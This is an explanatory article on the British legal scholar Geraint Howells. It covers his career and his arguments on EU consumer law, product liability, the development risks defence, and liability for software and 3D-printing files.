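# Geraint Howells and his work on consumer law and product liability

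## His field, academic posts and advisory roles

Geraint Howells is a British legal scholar who works on consumer law and product liability. He is Established Professor at the University of Galway in Ireland. He previously held chairs at three English universities and ran law schools in Lancaster, Manchester and Hong Kong. He has also been a consultant to the European Commission, the British government and consumer organisations. Practising lawyers may know him better as general editor of a reference book on product liability. The subject has drawn new attention as legislators work out who should pay when software causes an injury.

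### Consumer law and product liability

Consumer law protects people who buy from businesses, with rules on sales, contract terms, marketing, safety and redress. Product liability, which overlaps with it, is legal responsibility for injury or damage caused by an unsafe product, and it can also protect people who did not buy the product.

Suppose a new kettle explodes and scalds the owner's guest. The owner has a contract with the shop and can claim under the law on sale of goods, but the guest ordinarily has no contract to rely on. The guest could sue the manufacturer in negligence, but would have to prove that it failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by skipping a test that a careful firm would have run. This is hard to prove from outside the factory, and the claim fails if the firm was careful but still produced a defective kettle. Under strict liability, the guest must still prove the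 injury, the defect and the causal link between them, but not carelessness.

Britain adopted strict liability for products in Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the first EU product liability law, Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive). Under this law, a product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. Courts consider the product's warnings, the uses the producer could reasonably expect and when the product was supplied. A kettle that bursts in ordinary use is almost certainly defective, but one is not defective merely for boiling water.

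Under the much-disputed development risks defence, the producer escapes liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. If the kettle burst because a new plastic weakened in a way that no known test could detect, the guest may get nothing. Supporters argue that without the defence, firms would hold back new products. Critics answer that it leaves the injured person to bear the losses that innovation causes, and brings questions about the producer's conduct back into a law meant to exclude them.

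*The Law of Product Liability, Second edition* (Howells, Birds, Cartwright and colleagues, 2007) centres on strict liability under the 1987 Act, but it has separate chapters on contract and negligence because these older claims still matter in litigation.

### Academic career

Howells holds an LLB, the usual first law degree in Britain. By October 2015 his career had lasted about three decades, according to *Harmonisation of consumer and contract law* (Gibb, 2015), a report of a lecture he gave in Hong Kong. The publication list in the University of Galway's *Prof Geraint Howells* starts in 1990 with an article on credit unions, written with Gerwyn Griffiths.

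Howells first held a chair (a full professorship) at Sheffield, according to his University of Galway research profile. He then held a chair at Lancaster, where he also headed the law school, and was still there when *The Law of Product Liability* came out in March 2007. He next moved to Manchester, where he again held a chair and headed the law school.

Howells worked at Manchester in two separate periods, which short biographies tend to merge. He held the headship during the first, before he left for Hong Kong. He returned in 2019 as Professor of Commercial Law and also became Associate Dean in Humanities for Internationalisation. When NUI Galway (now the University of Galway) introduced him as a new dean in November 2020, it listed those two posts as current and the headship as past.

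Between the two Manchester periods he spent five years at City University of Hong Kong (CityU) as Dean of Law and Chair Professor of Commercial Law. CityU School of Law's *Letter from the Dean* (2020) says his deanship ended on 31 August 2019, so it began in about September 2014. The move also extended his research to Asia, and he could now ask how much of European consumer law would be useful there.

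As dean, Howells put much effort into sending students abroad. In a 2019 interview for CityU's *School of Law Newsletter*, he described a scheme that placed them at Monash University in Melbourne or University College, Oxford, for between a couple of weeks and a semester. Other students combined internships in mainland Chinese courts with study at Renmin University. Most preferred the shorter visits, but Howells wanted them to stay for a semester. The school arranged its courses so that work done overseas would fit the Hong Kong degree. By mid-2019 it had added a master's-level programme at Fribourg in Switzerland and was in talks with Bergen in Norway, a university known for maritime law. Chen Lei, the associate dean for external affairs, said that well over 80 per cent of undergraduates spent some time overseas.

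Howells was also planning courses on technology. In the interview, he gave the example of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when the parties disclose relevant documents. Law firms used to employ large numbers of people to read these documents, but a lawyer can now search them by keyword. Howells thought this might reduce the demand for junior lawyers. He wanted students to understand the algorithms behind such tools as well as how to use them.

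His share of the credit for the school's standing is harder to judge. The school ranked 45th in the world in the *Times Higher Education* law table of the time, and first for international outlook. But one of its best-known courses, a year-long master's degree for around 30 judges from mainland China, reached its tenth anniversary in 2019 and so began well before he arrived. In a public letter of thanks, his successor credits his deanship with better research, better students and a stronger staff. Such a letter is bound to be generous, but it also lists results that outsiders decided. In 2018–19 CityU students won an international commercial mediation competition in Hong Kong, and another team reached the last 32 of 378 at the Vis arbitration moot in Vienna, where students argue an invented commercial dispute. Howells contributed a chapter on promoting excellence in teaching and research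 to a 2019 book about leading change in universities.

He stayed a little over a year at Manchester the second time. In January 2021 he became Executive Dean of the College of Business, Public Policy and Law at Galway. The job was wider than running a law school because the college also contains the J.E. Cairnes School of Business and Economics and the Shannon College of Hotel Management. Howells said on his appointment that this combination of subjects had attracted him because it suited research across disciplines. He kept a visiting professorship at Manchester.

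Howells is no longer dean of the University of Galway's College of Business, Public Policy & Law, although several university web pages still give him the title. In January 2025 the university announced that Alma McCarthy, then dean of its business school, would take over on 1 March, and it thanked Howells for four years of leadership. McCarthy spoke as Executive Dean in a later university announcement, so the handover went ahead. The University of Fribourg's *Prof. Geraint Howells*, which lists him as the teacher of a course on product liability, describes him as Established Professor at Galway and a former dean. The professorship probably came with the deanship. Galway's advertisement for his successor, *Executive Dean of the College of Business, Public Policy & Law* (2024), offered a permanent contract at the rank of Established Professor, while McCarthy's term as dean runs for four years,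 so a dean who steps down can remain as a professor.

### The bar

Howells became a barrister in 2002 through a special route for distinguished academics. Most barristers in England and Wales qualify through a vocational course and a period of supervised practice. They argue cases in court and give specialist opinions, usually as self-employed members of chambers who share premises and clerks. Howells joined Gough Square Chambers in London, and by March 2007 he was giving it as an affiliation alongside his Lancaster professorship.

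His choice of chambers, Gough Square, fitted his research closely. Chambers' *Consumer Law*, a legal directory ranking, places Gough Square in its top band for consumer law at the London bar. Its barristers handle consumer credit, food and trading regulation, and health and safety for businesses, local authorities and individuals. Its website also describes work on standard contract terms, online selling and subscriptions. In 2010 Howells wrote in the *Law Quarterly Review* about what he called an explosion of consumer credit litigation.

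He no longer practises as a barrister. The University of Rijeka's *Geraint Howells* describes his time at Gough Square as past, and Fribourg lists him as non-practising. He has influenced the law mainly through writing, teaching and advice. He received an LLD (Doctor of Laws) in 2014.

### Advisory and professional roles

For decades, European consumer law has come largely from EU directives, which each member state turns into national law. Academics can try to influence this process at several stages, and Howells has worked at most of them. An author note reproduced in Ample Reads' *Geraint Howells* describes him as a frequent consultant to the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) and the National Consumer Council (NCC). The DTI was the British ministry responsible for consumer policy, and the NCC was a publicly funded body that represented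 consumers to government and industry. Both had closed by the end of 2008, so he worked for them before his time in Hong Kong.

These clients had different aims. The Commission was building a single European market, the ministry had to consider British firms as well as their customers, and the NCC spoke only for consumers. This range suggests that both officials and campaigners found his advice usable. The note lists only the clients' names, so crediting him with any particular rule would be a guess.

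The same note lists him as a member of the European Consumer Law Group, in which academics and lawyers from consumer organisations commented on European policy and proposed legislation. He also belonged to the Acquis Group, a network of scholars named after the *acquis communautaire*, the EU's existing body of law. EU private law had developed piecemeal, through separate directives on subjects such as doorstep selling, package holidays and unfair terms. The group set out to identify the principles these rules had in common and to state them in an orderly form. Howells's biographies describe its work as covering both contract law and tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which includes product liability. He wrote on both, publishing a chapter in 2006 on the role of the *acquis* in consumer law and another in 2008 on whether Europe had really harmonised product liability.

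The European Law Institute is an association of judges, practitioners and academics that drafts model rules and recommendations for European lawmakers. Its website has a biography of Howells, which does not mention what part he has played in the institute's work.

He is also a former president of the International Association of Consumer Law, which brings together specialists from well beyond Europe. The association's main public work is holding conferences. Its online meeting in September 2020 on Covid-19 and consumers had speakers from the United States, Brazil, Georgia and India, according to the University of Nottingham's *International Association of Consumer Law Conference on Covid-19* (2020). At the association's eighteenth conference, in Hamburg in July 2023, two Nottingham professors spoke about advertising that targets people by their emotions, according to a later notice from the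 university. These meetings are not evidence of what Howells did as president.

Howells edited the *Consumer Law Journal* for many years and sits on the editorial board of the *Journal of Consumer Policy*. By January 2024 he had also joined the board of the *European Review of Private Law*, according to the University of Reading's *Modernising Product Liability for the Technological Age* (2024), a notice for a seminar he gave there. He has also edited the book series Markets and Law, which began with the publisher Ashgate and is now with Routledge. For Ashgate he edited the *Yearbook of Consumer Law*, with volumes for 2007 and 2008. In 2008 and 2009 he and James Kirkbride signed six joint editorials in the *International Journal of Law and Management*.

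Six months after leaving the deanship, Howells chaired a one-day symposium at Galway on 5 September 2025. The programme in the University of Galway's *Galway Discussions on the Future of Consumer and Contract Law* opened with a conversation about what role the law should have in protecting consumers. Howells spoke with Hans Micklitz of the European University Institute in Florence and Thomas Wilhelmsson of Helsinki, with whom he had written a book on unfair commercial practices. Martin Hogg of Galway then spoke on drafting a statement of contract law for Scotland, and Karen Lynch-Shally of Maynooth on consumer law in financial services. In the last session, Howells discussed consumer law at the borders of the EU with James Devenney and Chris Willett, who had both written with him before. Scholars from Lausanne, Bergen and Reading were to contribute online. Switzerland, Norway and Britain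 are outside the EU but trade heavily with it, and each has to decide how closely to follow consumer rules it has no vote on.

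## Books and arguments on European consumer law, 1990 to 2018

Between 1990 and 2018 Howells wrote mostly about European law, and he repeatedly discussed how much national parliaments and courts should still decide. He thought the 1985 Directive had usefully given lawyers across Europe a common vocabulary, and he wanted consumers to have more protection. But he objected to the European Commission's approach, because from about 2002 it increasingly treated consumer protection as a means of building the single market.

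### The books and their co-authors

Howells wrote two of the earlier books alone. In *Comparative Product Liability*, from the early 1990s, he compared countries' rules on unsafe products. *Consumer Product Safety* (1998) is about how officials can keep dangerous products off the market or order their withdrawal before anyone is hurt. He was general editor of *The Law of Product Liability* (2007) and also wrote its introduction and a chapter of nearly 180 pages on strict liability, according to the University of Galway's list of his publications.

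Howells wrote the textbook *Consumer Protection Law* (second edition, 2005) with Stephen Weatherill, an EU lawyer at Oxford. Weatherill had studied how the EU and its member states divide the power to make law, which became the main issue in Howells's articles. EU law had long removed national rules that obstructed imports without good reason, and Weatherill wrote approvingly of "a bonfire of red-tape". Howells (2006) quoted him in *The Rise of European Consumer Law* and agreed up to a point, since some so-called consumer protection only shielded local firms or raised prices. But a government could traditionally keep a rule by showing that its consumers needed it, and it can't do so under maximum harmonisation, which forbids member states to give more protection than the EU rule.

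Howells and Weatherill kept contributing to each other's projects. Weatherill wrote on competition policy for the 2007 *Yearbook of Consumer Law*, which Howells co-edited. That year Howells wrote a chapter for a book on the EU's new Unfair Commercial Practices Directive that Weatherill edited with Ulf Bernitz. Howells asked in the chapter's title whether the directive was a missed opportunity.

Howells's most regular collaborator on EU law was Thomas Wilhelmsson, who sat on Finland's Market Court for ten years. They wrote *EC Consumer Law* (1997) when the EU was passing consumer directives in quick succession, and reviewed the state of the subject in *Consumer Law – Has it Come of Age?* (2003). Hans-W. Micklitz joined them for *European Fair Trading Law* (2008), a study of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and Howells wrote the chapter on aggressive selling. The directive mattered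 a good deal in Britain, which had relied on detailed rules against particular practices and had no general ban on unfair ones.

Christian Twigg-Flesner had just begun his doctorate when *EC Consumer Law* was being written. He became a professor at Hull and then Warwick, working on European contract law and the effects of digital technology. He and Howells published the article "What sort of Europe do consumers want?" in 2005, and they edited the *Yearbook* with Annette Nordhausen and Deborah Parry. They later wrote together on software and 3D printing.

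*Rethinking EU Consumer Law* (2017), which Howells and Twigg-Flesner wrote with Wilhelmsson, is their largest joint work on EU law. The three started afresh because so much had changed since 1997. Howells led on the introduction, credit, product liability and enforcement; Twigg-Flesner led on unfair practices, information duties, sales and the conclusion; and Wilhelmsson dealt with unfair contract terms. All three accepted responsibility for the whole book, so it is a fair guide to Howells's views by then, though the views in it are not always his alone.

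They argued that strong consumer law is good for European business. If the law punishes shoddy goods, honest firms do not have to compete with firms that cut corners, and buyers abroad learn to trust European products. They also pointed out that many countries had copied the 1985 Directive, while few wanted the American system, with its class actions and large damages awards. But the copying shows only that legislators admired the rules. It is much harder to establish whether foreign customers pay more for a German car because of EU consumer law.

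### The limits of information

Disclosure duties appeal to EU legislators because they are easier to agree on than basic standards. A country can accept a duty to disclose the terms of a deal without changing its view of what a fair deal is.

In *The potential and limits of consumer empowerment by information*, Howells (2005) accepted that consumers benefit from knowing more and that informed shoppers make firms compete, but he questioned how well people use the information. Traditional economic models assume that buyers weigh it rationally, while behavioural economics, the study of how people actually make economic decisions, suggests that they often do not. Howells therefore argued that governments should think harder about how firms present information. They should also consider other tools, such as bans or a change in the default, the rule that applies when the consumer does nothing.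 The law can also spread the risk, so that a consumer who chooses badly or is unlucky does not bear the whole loss.

In 2017, Howells and colleagues suggested showing credit card customers how much they had paid in interest and charges over the past year. Few people study the interest rate in a card agreement, but these personal figures are harder to ignore. Howells and colleagues also discussed medicine leaflets, where a long list of side effects can make the important one easy to miss. A court may be reluctant to blame a manufacturer for giving too many warnings, especially if the leaflet mentioned the harm that occurred.

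Howells and colleagues used the same reasoning to criticise the "average consumer", the imaginary person EU courts use to judge whether a practice is misleading. The European Court of Justice describes this person as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". They thought this description had little empirical support and made protection look like something only a few vulnerable people need, whereas in their view consumers as a class are badly placed to look after themselves.

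The American scholar George Priest had argued that safety features raise prices and can put products out of reach of poorer buyers. Howells and colleagues accepted that replacing information with compulsory standards could have this effect, but thought it justified where the danger was serious, because people cannot accurately judge the risk they would be taking for a lower price. This argument is persuasive for a heater that may catch fire but weaker for small risks that a buyer can understand, and they limited it to fundamental safety.

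Tobacco is a hard case for product liability, since everyone now knows the risk and the product kills when people use it as intended. Howells wrote a book about it, *The Tobacco Challenge* (2011). He and his colleagues later wrote that cigarettes would be defective by ordinary standards if society were not so used to them. They saw some sense in proposals to make tobacco companies pay for the diseases smoking causes, even where nobody can prove the link in a particular case. But they would not extend this to every product that plays a part in an injury, because a knife manufacturer would then have to pay for stabbings.

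### Uniform rules and national protection

Most early consumer directives set minimum standards that member states could exceed. A maximum harmonisation directive allows neither weaker nor stricter national rules. The Commission argued that businesses will hesitate to sell abroad if each country can impose unexpected, stricter rules, and that a single set of rules would let even small firms sell throughout the EU and give consumers more choice. The preamble to the 1985 Directive, as set out by Burton (2001) in *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others*, gives a similar reason, that differences in liability may distort competition and affect the movement of goods.

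In his 2006 article, Howells strengthened this case before answering it. Some scholars had argued that differences in contract law cannot distort competition, because every seller in a market faces the same law. Howells replied that firms design their products with their likely liability in mind. A firm from a country with weak consumer rights may sensibly make cheaper, less reliable goods, then face ruinous claims when it exports them. Sellers in a market also do not all face the same law, since consumers targeted by a foreign trader can often rely on the protections of their home country.

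Howells thought the case for a uniform rule depended on the kind of rule. If two countries require different plugs or warning labels, a manufacturer has to make two versions, so a uniform rule plainly helps. A general liability rule does not require any particular design or label, and if claims cost slightly more in one country, the firm can charge slightly more there. Large companies, which dominate cross-border trade, can pay for legal advice and often work to the strictest standard anyway. Howells conceded that the Commission had a stronger argument about small firms, but he thought these firms worried more about finding customers than about foreign consumer law.

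He also doubted that uniformity was achievable. Europeans disagree about whether a baby's high chair should have a harness, which some parents see as a safety feature and others as an unnecessary restraint. Courts differ too. French judges had found a tyre defective because it exploded, without insisting on an explanation, but an English judge would probably have wanted one.

His best evidence came from the 1985 Directive. In 2002 the European Court of Justice confirmed that it was a maximum harmonisation measure, and ruled against France and Greece for letting consumers recover the first €500 of property damage, which the directive excludes. France also lost the right to hold shops liable on the same terms as manufacturers. Yet the directive leaves compensation for pain and suffering to national law, which can make a far greater difference to what a producer pays. Howells thought it absurd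 to require uniformity on small matters but not on large ones, and noted that nobody had shown the large differences to be harming trade. The United States has a thriving common market even though product liability varies from state to state, but this doesn't show how much more trade there would be if the laws were uniform.

Howells feared that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive would reduce consumer protection. The Commission argued that the directive's general ban would cover every unfair practice, so no country would need stricter rules. But the ban applies only to conduct likely to change a consumer's economic decision. It could therefore miss spam, which most people delete without buying anything, and the withdrawal of after-sales advice, which happens when the customer has nothing left to decide. Howells wanted at least a safeguard clause, like the one already in EU product safety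 law, to let governments act against harmful practices that the drafters had not foreseen.

The dispute intensified over contract law in 2008, when the Commission proposed a Consumer Rights Directive that would have ended consumers' right in some countries to reject faulty goods immediately, as well as Nordic controls on the main terms of a contract. In *The current limits of European harmonisation in consumer contract law* (2011), Howells and Reich considered which parts needed uniform rules and which needed only minimum standards. The EU eventually dropped the proposal's provisions on sales and unfair terms.

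In 2011 the Commission instead proposed a Common European Sales Law, which would have left national law alone and created separate rules for cross-border sales. Howells contributed to a scholarly commentary on the text, but in 2012 he also published a short article called "CESL – A Conscientious Objector". The objection, as stated in the 2017 book, is that it is hard to justify giving people different rights depending on whether they buy locally, online or from another member state. Twigg-Flesner, who had written a book in favour of rules for cross-border transactions only, was less sure, and argued in 2015 that a dual system could work even if this one might not. His co-authors acknowledged the disagreement in a footnote. The Commission withdrew the proposal.

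### What the Commission's review left out

Howells disliked the way the Court was enforcing the 1985 Directive, but he did not see that as a reason to leave the Directive unchanged. The Commission has to report on the Directive every five years. Its third report appeared on 14 September 2006 and drew on two studies, one by the law firm Lovells and one on the development risks defence by the Fondazione Rosselli, according to Mondaq's *European Commission´s Third Report on the Product Liability Directive*.

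Howells and Fairgrieve (2007) replied to the European Commission's review in *Rethinking Product Liability*, published in the *Modern Law Review*. In their subtitle, they call this rethinking "a missing element" in the review. Duncan Fairgrieve, of the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, had already written with Howells on product safety, and the two later wrote about group claims by consumers.

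The directive's preamble sets out the aim of "a fair apportionment of the risks" of modern production but does not explain what would be fair. In 2006 Howells called the directive's definition of defect circular, since nothing in the text settles how much safety people are entitled to expect. The 2017 book gives an example of the resulting confusion. The Commission's third report discussed how some countries had helped claimants who had difficulty proving fault, although the directive was meant to spare claimants from proving it.

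Aspirin shows why the missing policy matters. It helps millions of people and causes internal bleeding in a few, so nobody would ban it. One could argue that the manufacturer should compensate those few and spread the cost over everyone who benefits, or that a useful drug with a known side effect is not defective. Howells and colleagues favoured sharing such risks more widely, but admitted that the directive gives courts no clear instruction to do so.

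The development risks defence, which protects producers from liability for undiscoverable defects, adds to the uncertainty. It could still protect the maker of another thalidomide, the drug that injured unborn children and started the campaign for strict liability in Europe. The defence does not concern products that merely became old-fashioned. A car sold without rear seat belts when most cars had none does not become defective because standards later rose. The Commission originally proposed liability even for undiscoverable defects, but some governments feared for their high-risk industries, and the final text made the defence optional for member states. Only Finland and Luxembourg left it out altogether.

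Even the scope of the defence is disputed. In 1997 the European Court held that a producer must take account of the most advanced knowledge, but only if it was accessible. The Court's adviser in the case gave the example of a paper published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer could not be expected to know. Howells and colleagues worried more about research inside drug companies. These firms are often the first to learn of a danger, and it would be strange if they could preserve the defence by keeping their findings secret.

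There was a reasonable case for leaving the directive unchanged, since it had caused few problems for trade and reopening it might have upset a compromise that took years to reach. Lovells had also found little support for making it the only route to compensation. But stability was less useful to people whose claims depended on the meaning of "defect", as the English cases were showing.

### When a producer's best is not enough

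The leading early case was about infected blood. Mr Justice Burton heard claims from 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions or blood products after 1 March 1988, when the Consumer Protection Act came into force. One was a seven-year-old boy who needed blood after a road accident and later cleared the virus. Another was a 45-year-old woman, infected during routine surgery, who developed cirrhosis and needed a liver transplant.

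The blood service could not have screened the earliest donations. An American company, Chiron, announced in May 1988 that it had identified the virus, and details of a test emerged only the following year. Britain introduced screening on 1 September 1991. The claimants did not allege at the trial that the service had been negligent, but argued that it was liable anyway.

Burton agreed, and held that a court deciding whether a product is defective must ignore whether the producer could have avoided the danger, and how difficult or expensive that would have been. Otherwise the trial would turn back into an argument about negligence, with the expert evidence that requires. The court had to consider the safety the public at large could legitimately expect, and an infected bag of blood fell short of it. The development risks defence also failed. CMS's *The Hepatitis C case* explains that the service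 knew some blood carried the infection, and it made no difference that nobody could tell which bags. The government chose not to appeal, partly to spare the claimants more uncertainty, according to Hansard's *HL Deb 23 April 2001 vol 625 c24WA* (2001).

Fifteen years later another High Court judge, Hickinbottom (2016), took a different approach in *Wilkes v DePuy International Limited*. The case concerned a man whose artificial hip failed three years after the operation, when its steel stem broke at a groove in the neck. The groove helped to protect ceramic heads from cracking, but this man's hip had a metal head and did not need it. DePuy had tested similar stems for up to ten million cycles, under a heavier load than the British standard required, and none had broken.

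Hickinbottom reasoned that no medical product is completely safe, so its safety has to be judged against its benefits. Regulators had approved the stem on that basis. He found that the stem was not defective, and DePuy won. DAC Beachcroft's *The Consumer Protection Act revisited* called the ruling a radical reappraisal that all manufacturers would welcome. The firm was hardly neutral, having acted for the losing side in the blood case, but the ruling did change the approach.

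Howells (2018), in *Product Liability*, compared what are evidently these two High Court decisions. His subtitle gives his position that a producer that has done its best may still be liable, because what consumers expect ought to count. He thought the results could be reconciled but represented different models of liability, and he preferred the model based on a realistic view of what consumers expect.

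Both results may be right because the facts differed. The blood service did not mean to supply infected blood, whereas DePuy's hip stem was made as designed. It is easier to say that a faulty example falls short of expectations than to condemn a whole design, because every design trades some safety for cost or performance. Howells and colleagues had accepted in 2017 that judges would probably have to weigh risks against benefits in design cases. Jane Stapleton, a leading scholar of product liability, went further and thought this weighing brought strict liability back to something like negligence.

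Howells's preference makes most sense as an argument about who should pay for injuries. Approval by a regulator means that a product does enough good to be on sale, but neither approval nor careful testing by the manufacturer settles whether the few people it injures should bear the cost themselves. The European Court had moved closer to his view in 2015, in a case on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. It held that a device could be defective because others in the same series had a potential fault, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty.

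The word "realistic" makes Howells's test hard to apply. A patient may well expect a new hip not to snap after three years, but one whose surgeon has explained that a small number of implants fail may expect less. On that view, the ordinary failure of a good implant does not fall short of anyone's expectations. The test therefore needs a way to decide whose expectations count and how far a warning can lower them. Burton had already asked whether a warning might amount to an attempt to exclude liability, which the directive forbids. Howells and colleagues would give weight to a specific warning that helps someone decide whether to take an unavoidable risk, but not to a vague one meant to protect the producer.

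English judges have since followed Hickinbottom. In May 2018, a month after Howells's article appeared, Mrs Justice Andrews rejected claims by 312 people over another DePuy hip, which had shed metal debris. Capsticks' *Judge finds DePuy metal-on-metal hip implant not "defective"* (2018) summarises her test as whether a product has an abnormal potential for harm, which differs from asking what patients expect. In December 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, published the terms of its product liability review. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the review will consider whether the definition of defect should change because claimants find it so hard to satisfy.

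## Hong Kong and the law of digital products, 2015 to 2019

In a public lecture at CityU in Hong Kong on 26 October 2015, about a year into his deanship, Howells drew on his criticism of the Commission to advise Asian countries. He said they could learn a good deal from European consumer law but should avoid Europe's recent mistake of letting trade policy shape it. Gibb quoted his worry that "excessive concern for internal market dimensions" might undermine a powerful consumer policy. Over the next four years, Howells wrote increasingly about software and other digital products. He wanted the law to keep the protection consumers already had and extend it where new technology left a gap.

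### Lessons for Asia

In the lecture, Howells said that consumer rights had improved significantly in China, Japan and South Korea, but that progress in Southeast Asia was patchy. He did not expect a formal set of rules for the whole continent. He thought governments could learn from one another and cooperate to help people who shop across borders, especially as a growing middle class was willing to travel for better goods. He was less sure that Asian consumers would insist on quality or enforce their rights as Europeans did.

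Howells found gaps in Hong Kong's consumer law, particularly in product liability and sales law. Hong Kong had no equivalent of Britain's 1987 Act, so a guest scalded by a faulty kettle ordinarily had to prove negligence. In a seminar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, *The History of Consumer Law in Hong Kong*, he reviewed failed reform proposals and argued for a coherent consumer policy, which he thought both residents and tourists who came to shop expected. He also published an article on Hong Kong reform in 2019.

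Howells, Twigg-Flesner, Micklitz and Chen Lei edited *Comparative Consumer Sales Law* (2018). Howells, Micklitz and colleagues also edited *Consumer Protection in Asia* (2022), which grew out of a two-day conference that CityU and the University of Helsinki held in Hong Kong in January 2017. Nearly half of the latter book consists of reports on 13 jurisdictions. Other chapters compare Asian countries with one another and with the EU, the United States, Australasia, Africa and Latin America.

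Many of the contributors wrote about weak enforcement. According to Zhou (2025), in *Consumer Protection in Asia*, a review of the book, many Asian countries have weak consumer organisations and regulators with few resources. These countries also rely heavily on administrative authorities to settle disputes, so courts seldom apply statutory rights. Two countries can therefore adopt similar laws and get different results. This qualifies the advice in the 2015 lecture, since borrowing European rules helps little without enforcement. Howells and Micklitz wrote in their introduction that Asian consumer law so far "largely reflects patterns from the Western world", and they named effective enforcement as a key goal.

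Zhou, who had written a book on how Chinese consumers pursue disputes, admired the coverage but thought the editors reflected too little on their material. Zhou suggested this might be because, as far as Zhou knew, none of the four specialised in Asian law. Zhou also wanted more on how consumers and businesses see the rules, which would have helped explain why people do or do not use their rights.

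Howells later recalled in *AI and Consumers* that technological development was a far stronger political force in Asia than consumer protection, and that seeing this while living there had reinforced his belief in traditional consumer rights.

### When software counts as a product

The 1985 Directive defines products as movable goods and electricity, and does not mention software. English judges had faced the same problem in contract law. They had sometimes treated a program on a disk as part of the goods, but it was unclear whether a downloaded program counted as goods. This distinction is odd, because a bug does the same harm whether the program is downloaded or supplied on a disk.

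In a 2017 chapter, Howells, Twigg-Flesner and Chris Willett, a professor of commercial law at Essex, instead distinguished mere information from software that does more than inform and whose defects can cause material harm. Only such software would be a product, and the medium, whether paper, disk or the internet, would make no difference. Product liability would cover a program that makes a heater overheat, but not a guide, printed or electronic, that wrongly describes a poisonous mushroom as edible. They thought courts could reasonably read the 1985 Directive this way.

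They gave a fuller reason in their later paper on 3D printing. Someone who receives information can decide how far to trust it and what to do, so it is fairer to hold the supplier liable only for carelessness. A person who feeds a design file into a printer makes no such judgment, because the file directly controls what the machine builds. This reasoning works well for software that controls a machine, but it is less helpful with an app that recommends a dose of insulin, where the patient injects the dose with little means of checking it.

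Howells regarded the inclusion of software as, at most, an adaptation of the existing law. When the EU later proposed to name software in the directive, CCIA Europe (2023), which represents technology companies, rejected this description and called the change a novelty that would cover situations previously out of scope. Harta and Mazzone, of the German think tank cep, thought the proposal would add legal certainty because lawyers had never agreed on whether software was covered. Calling the change a "clarification" is therefore defensible, but it would still be a practical change for a developer who had never expected to face such claims.

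### One faulty design file

A 3D printer builds an object in thin layers, following instructions in a computer-aided design (CAD) file. One person can therefore design a product, another can sell the design and a third can make the object. Howells and Willett discussed the resulting problems for contract and tort in *3D Printing* (2016). Howells, Twigg-Flesner and Willett later based a general argument on these problems in *Protecting the Values of Consumer Law in the Digital Economy*.

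The argument rests on what they called the need ethic, the view that the law should put protecting vulnerable consumers before business self-interest and consumer self-reliance. Willett had developed the idea in earlier work. Strict liability reflects this ethic because consumers usually know little about the risk of a defect, cannot bargain for a guarantee and may be unable to bear the loss, while a business can insure itself or raise its prices slightly. The three preferred "need" to "fairness" because either side can invoke fairness.

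They then concluded that 3D printing probably strengthened rather than weakened the case for protection, because the technology was new and many of the designers were amateurs. They added that online reviews could not replace strict liability, since reviewers are rarely experts, some are paid, and a dangerous flaw may appear only after the review.

Suppose a hobbyist designs a bracket for fixing a child's seat to a bicycle and makes one arm too thin. She sells the file through an online platform for £5. A buyer has a shop 3D-print the bracket, fits it and is hurt when it snaps.

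The hobbyist's position depends on whether she is a trader and whether she wanted to make a profit. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader who sells digital content is strictly liable to the buyer for its quality. To decide whether someone was a trader, British courts had looked at the number and regularity of their sales, a test that works badly online. The three borrowed an example from the American scholar Lucas Osborn, in which a student sells one file in three months, to her mother, and then 20,000 to strangers in the next three without doing any more work. They proposed looking instead at how often the hobbyist posts designs, how many different ones she offers and whether she advertises.

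Product liability law is stricter with the hobbyist who sells a CAD file. She has a defence only if she acted neither in the course of business nor for profit, so even a single sale for profit could make her liable. If she had given the file away as a hobby, the buyer would have to prove negligence. Product liability also depends on a CAD file being a product, which was uncertain, and the three wanted the law to say that it is. They admitted that the result might shock a hobbyist with no insurance. They considered a special category of "micro-producer", liable only up to a few hundred or a few thousand pounds, but decided that it would create two disputed boundaries rather than one. They suggested a campaign to warn hobbyists instead.

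The platform would ordinarily not be liable to the buyer for the defect, because it did not make the file or the bracket and only introduced the buyer to the seller.

The printing shop, by contrast, is probably liable even though it had never seen the design before. It has agreed to make and supply goods, so the 2015 Act requires them to be of satisfactory quality. EU sales law excused a seller when the fault came from materials the customer supplied, but the 2015 Act contained no such exception. The shop could reduce its risk of liability by warning the buyer that the bracket would be only as good as the file. The warning would protect it less against a product liability claim. The shop is a producer because it made the bracket, and the three expected courts to insist on a minimum level of safety whatever the customer had been told.

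The buyer can therefore sue the shop in contract or under product liability law. A child injured in the same accident has no contract with the shop but can still sue under product liability law. If the bracket snaps without hurting anyone or damaging anything else, the buyer has only the contract claim, because product liability does not cover damage to the defective product itself.

A buyer who printed the bracket at home would be much worse off. There would be no shop to sue, and the hobbyist might have no money or have given the file away. Howells and colleagues suggested filling such gaps with network liability, which would let the buyer claim against a business such as the platform, though they acknowledged that this would depart from legal tradition. The less radical proposal, on the file itself, has since become EU law. Stevens (2025) notes in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* that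 the 2024 Directive covers files for 3D printing.

### Old values and new technology

Howells (2019), in *Protecting Consumer Protection Values in the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, applied similar reasoning to the whole digital market. He reached a deliberately undramatic conclusion, remarking that "Nobody gets famous by saying things are not going to change much." He listed the core values of European consumer law as clear information, fair marketing and contract terms, reasonable expectations of quality and safety, effective enforcement, and accessible redress. People need these things whether they buy a record in a shop or stream the music.

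Scholars of law and technology distinguish two ways for the law to respond to new technology. Coherentism means clarifying and extending existing principles. Regulatory instrumentalism means designing new rules to reach a policy goal, with less concern for how they fit with existing law. Howells leaned towards coherentism because he thought the goals of consumer protection had not changed. He also feared that rules written for a particular technology would soon be out of date.

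The EU's 2019 directive on digital content was his best example. It requires digital content to match a trial version, just as sales law requires goods to match a sample. Someone who pays for a year of a service can expect it to work all year. The supplier normally gets a chance to fix a fault first, since all software has bugs. The directive also protects people who provide personal data instead of money, whereas the British Act of 2015 required a price.

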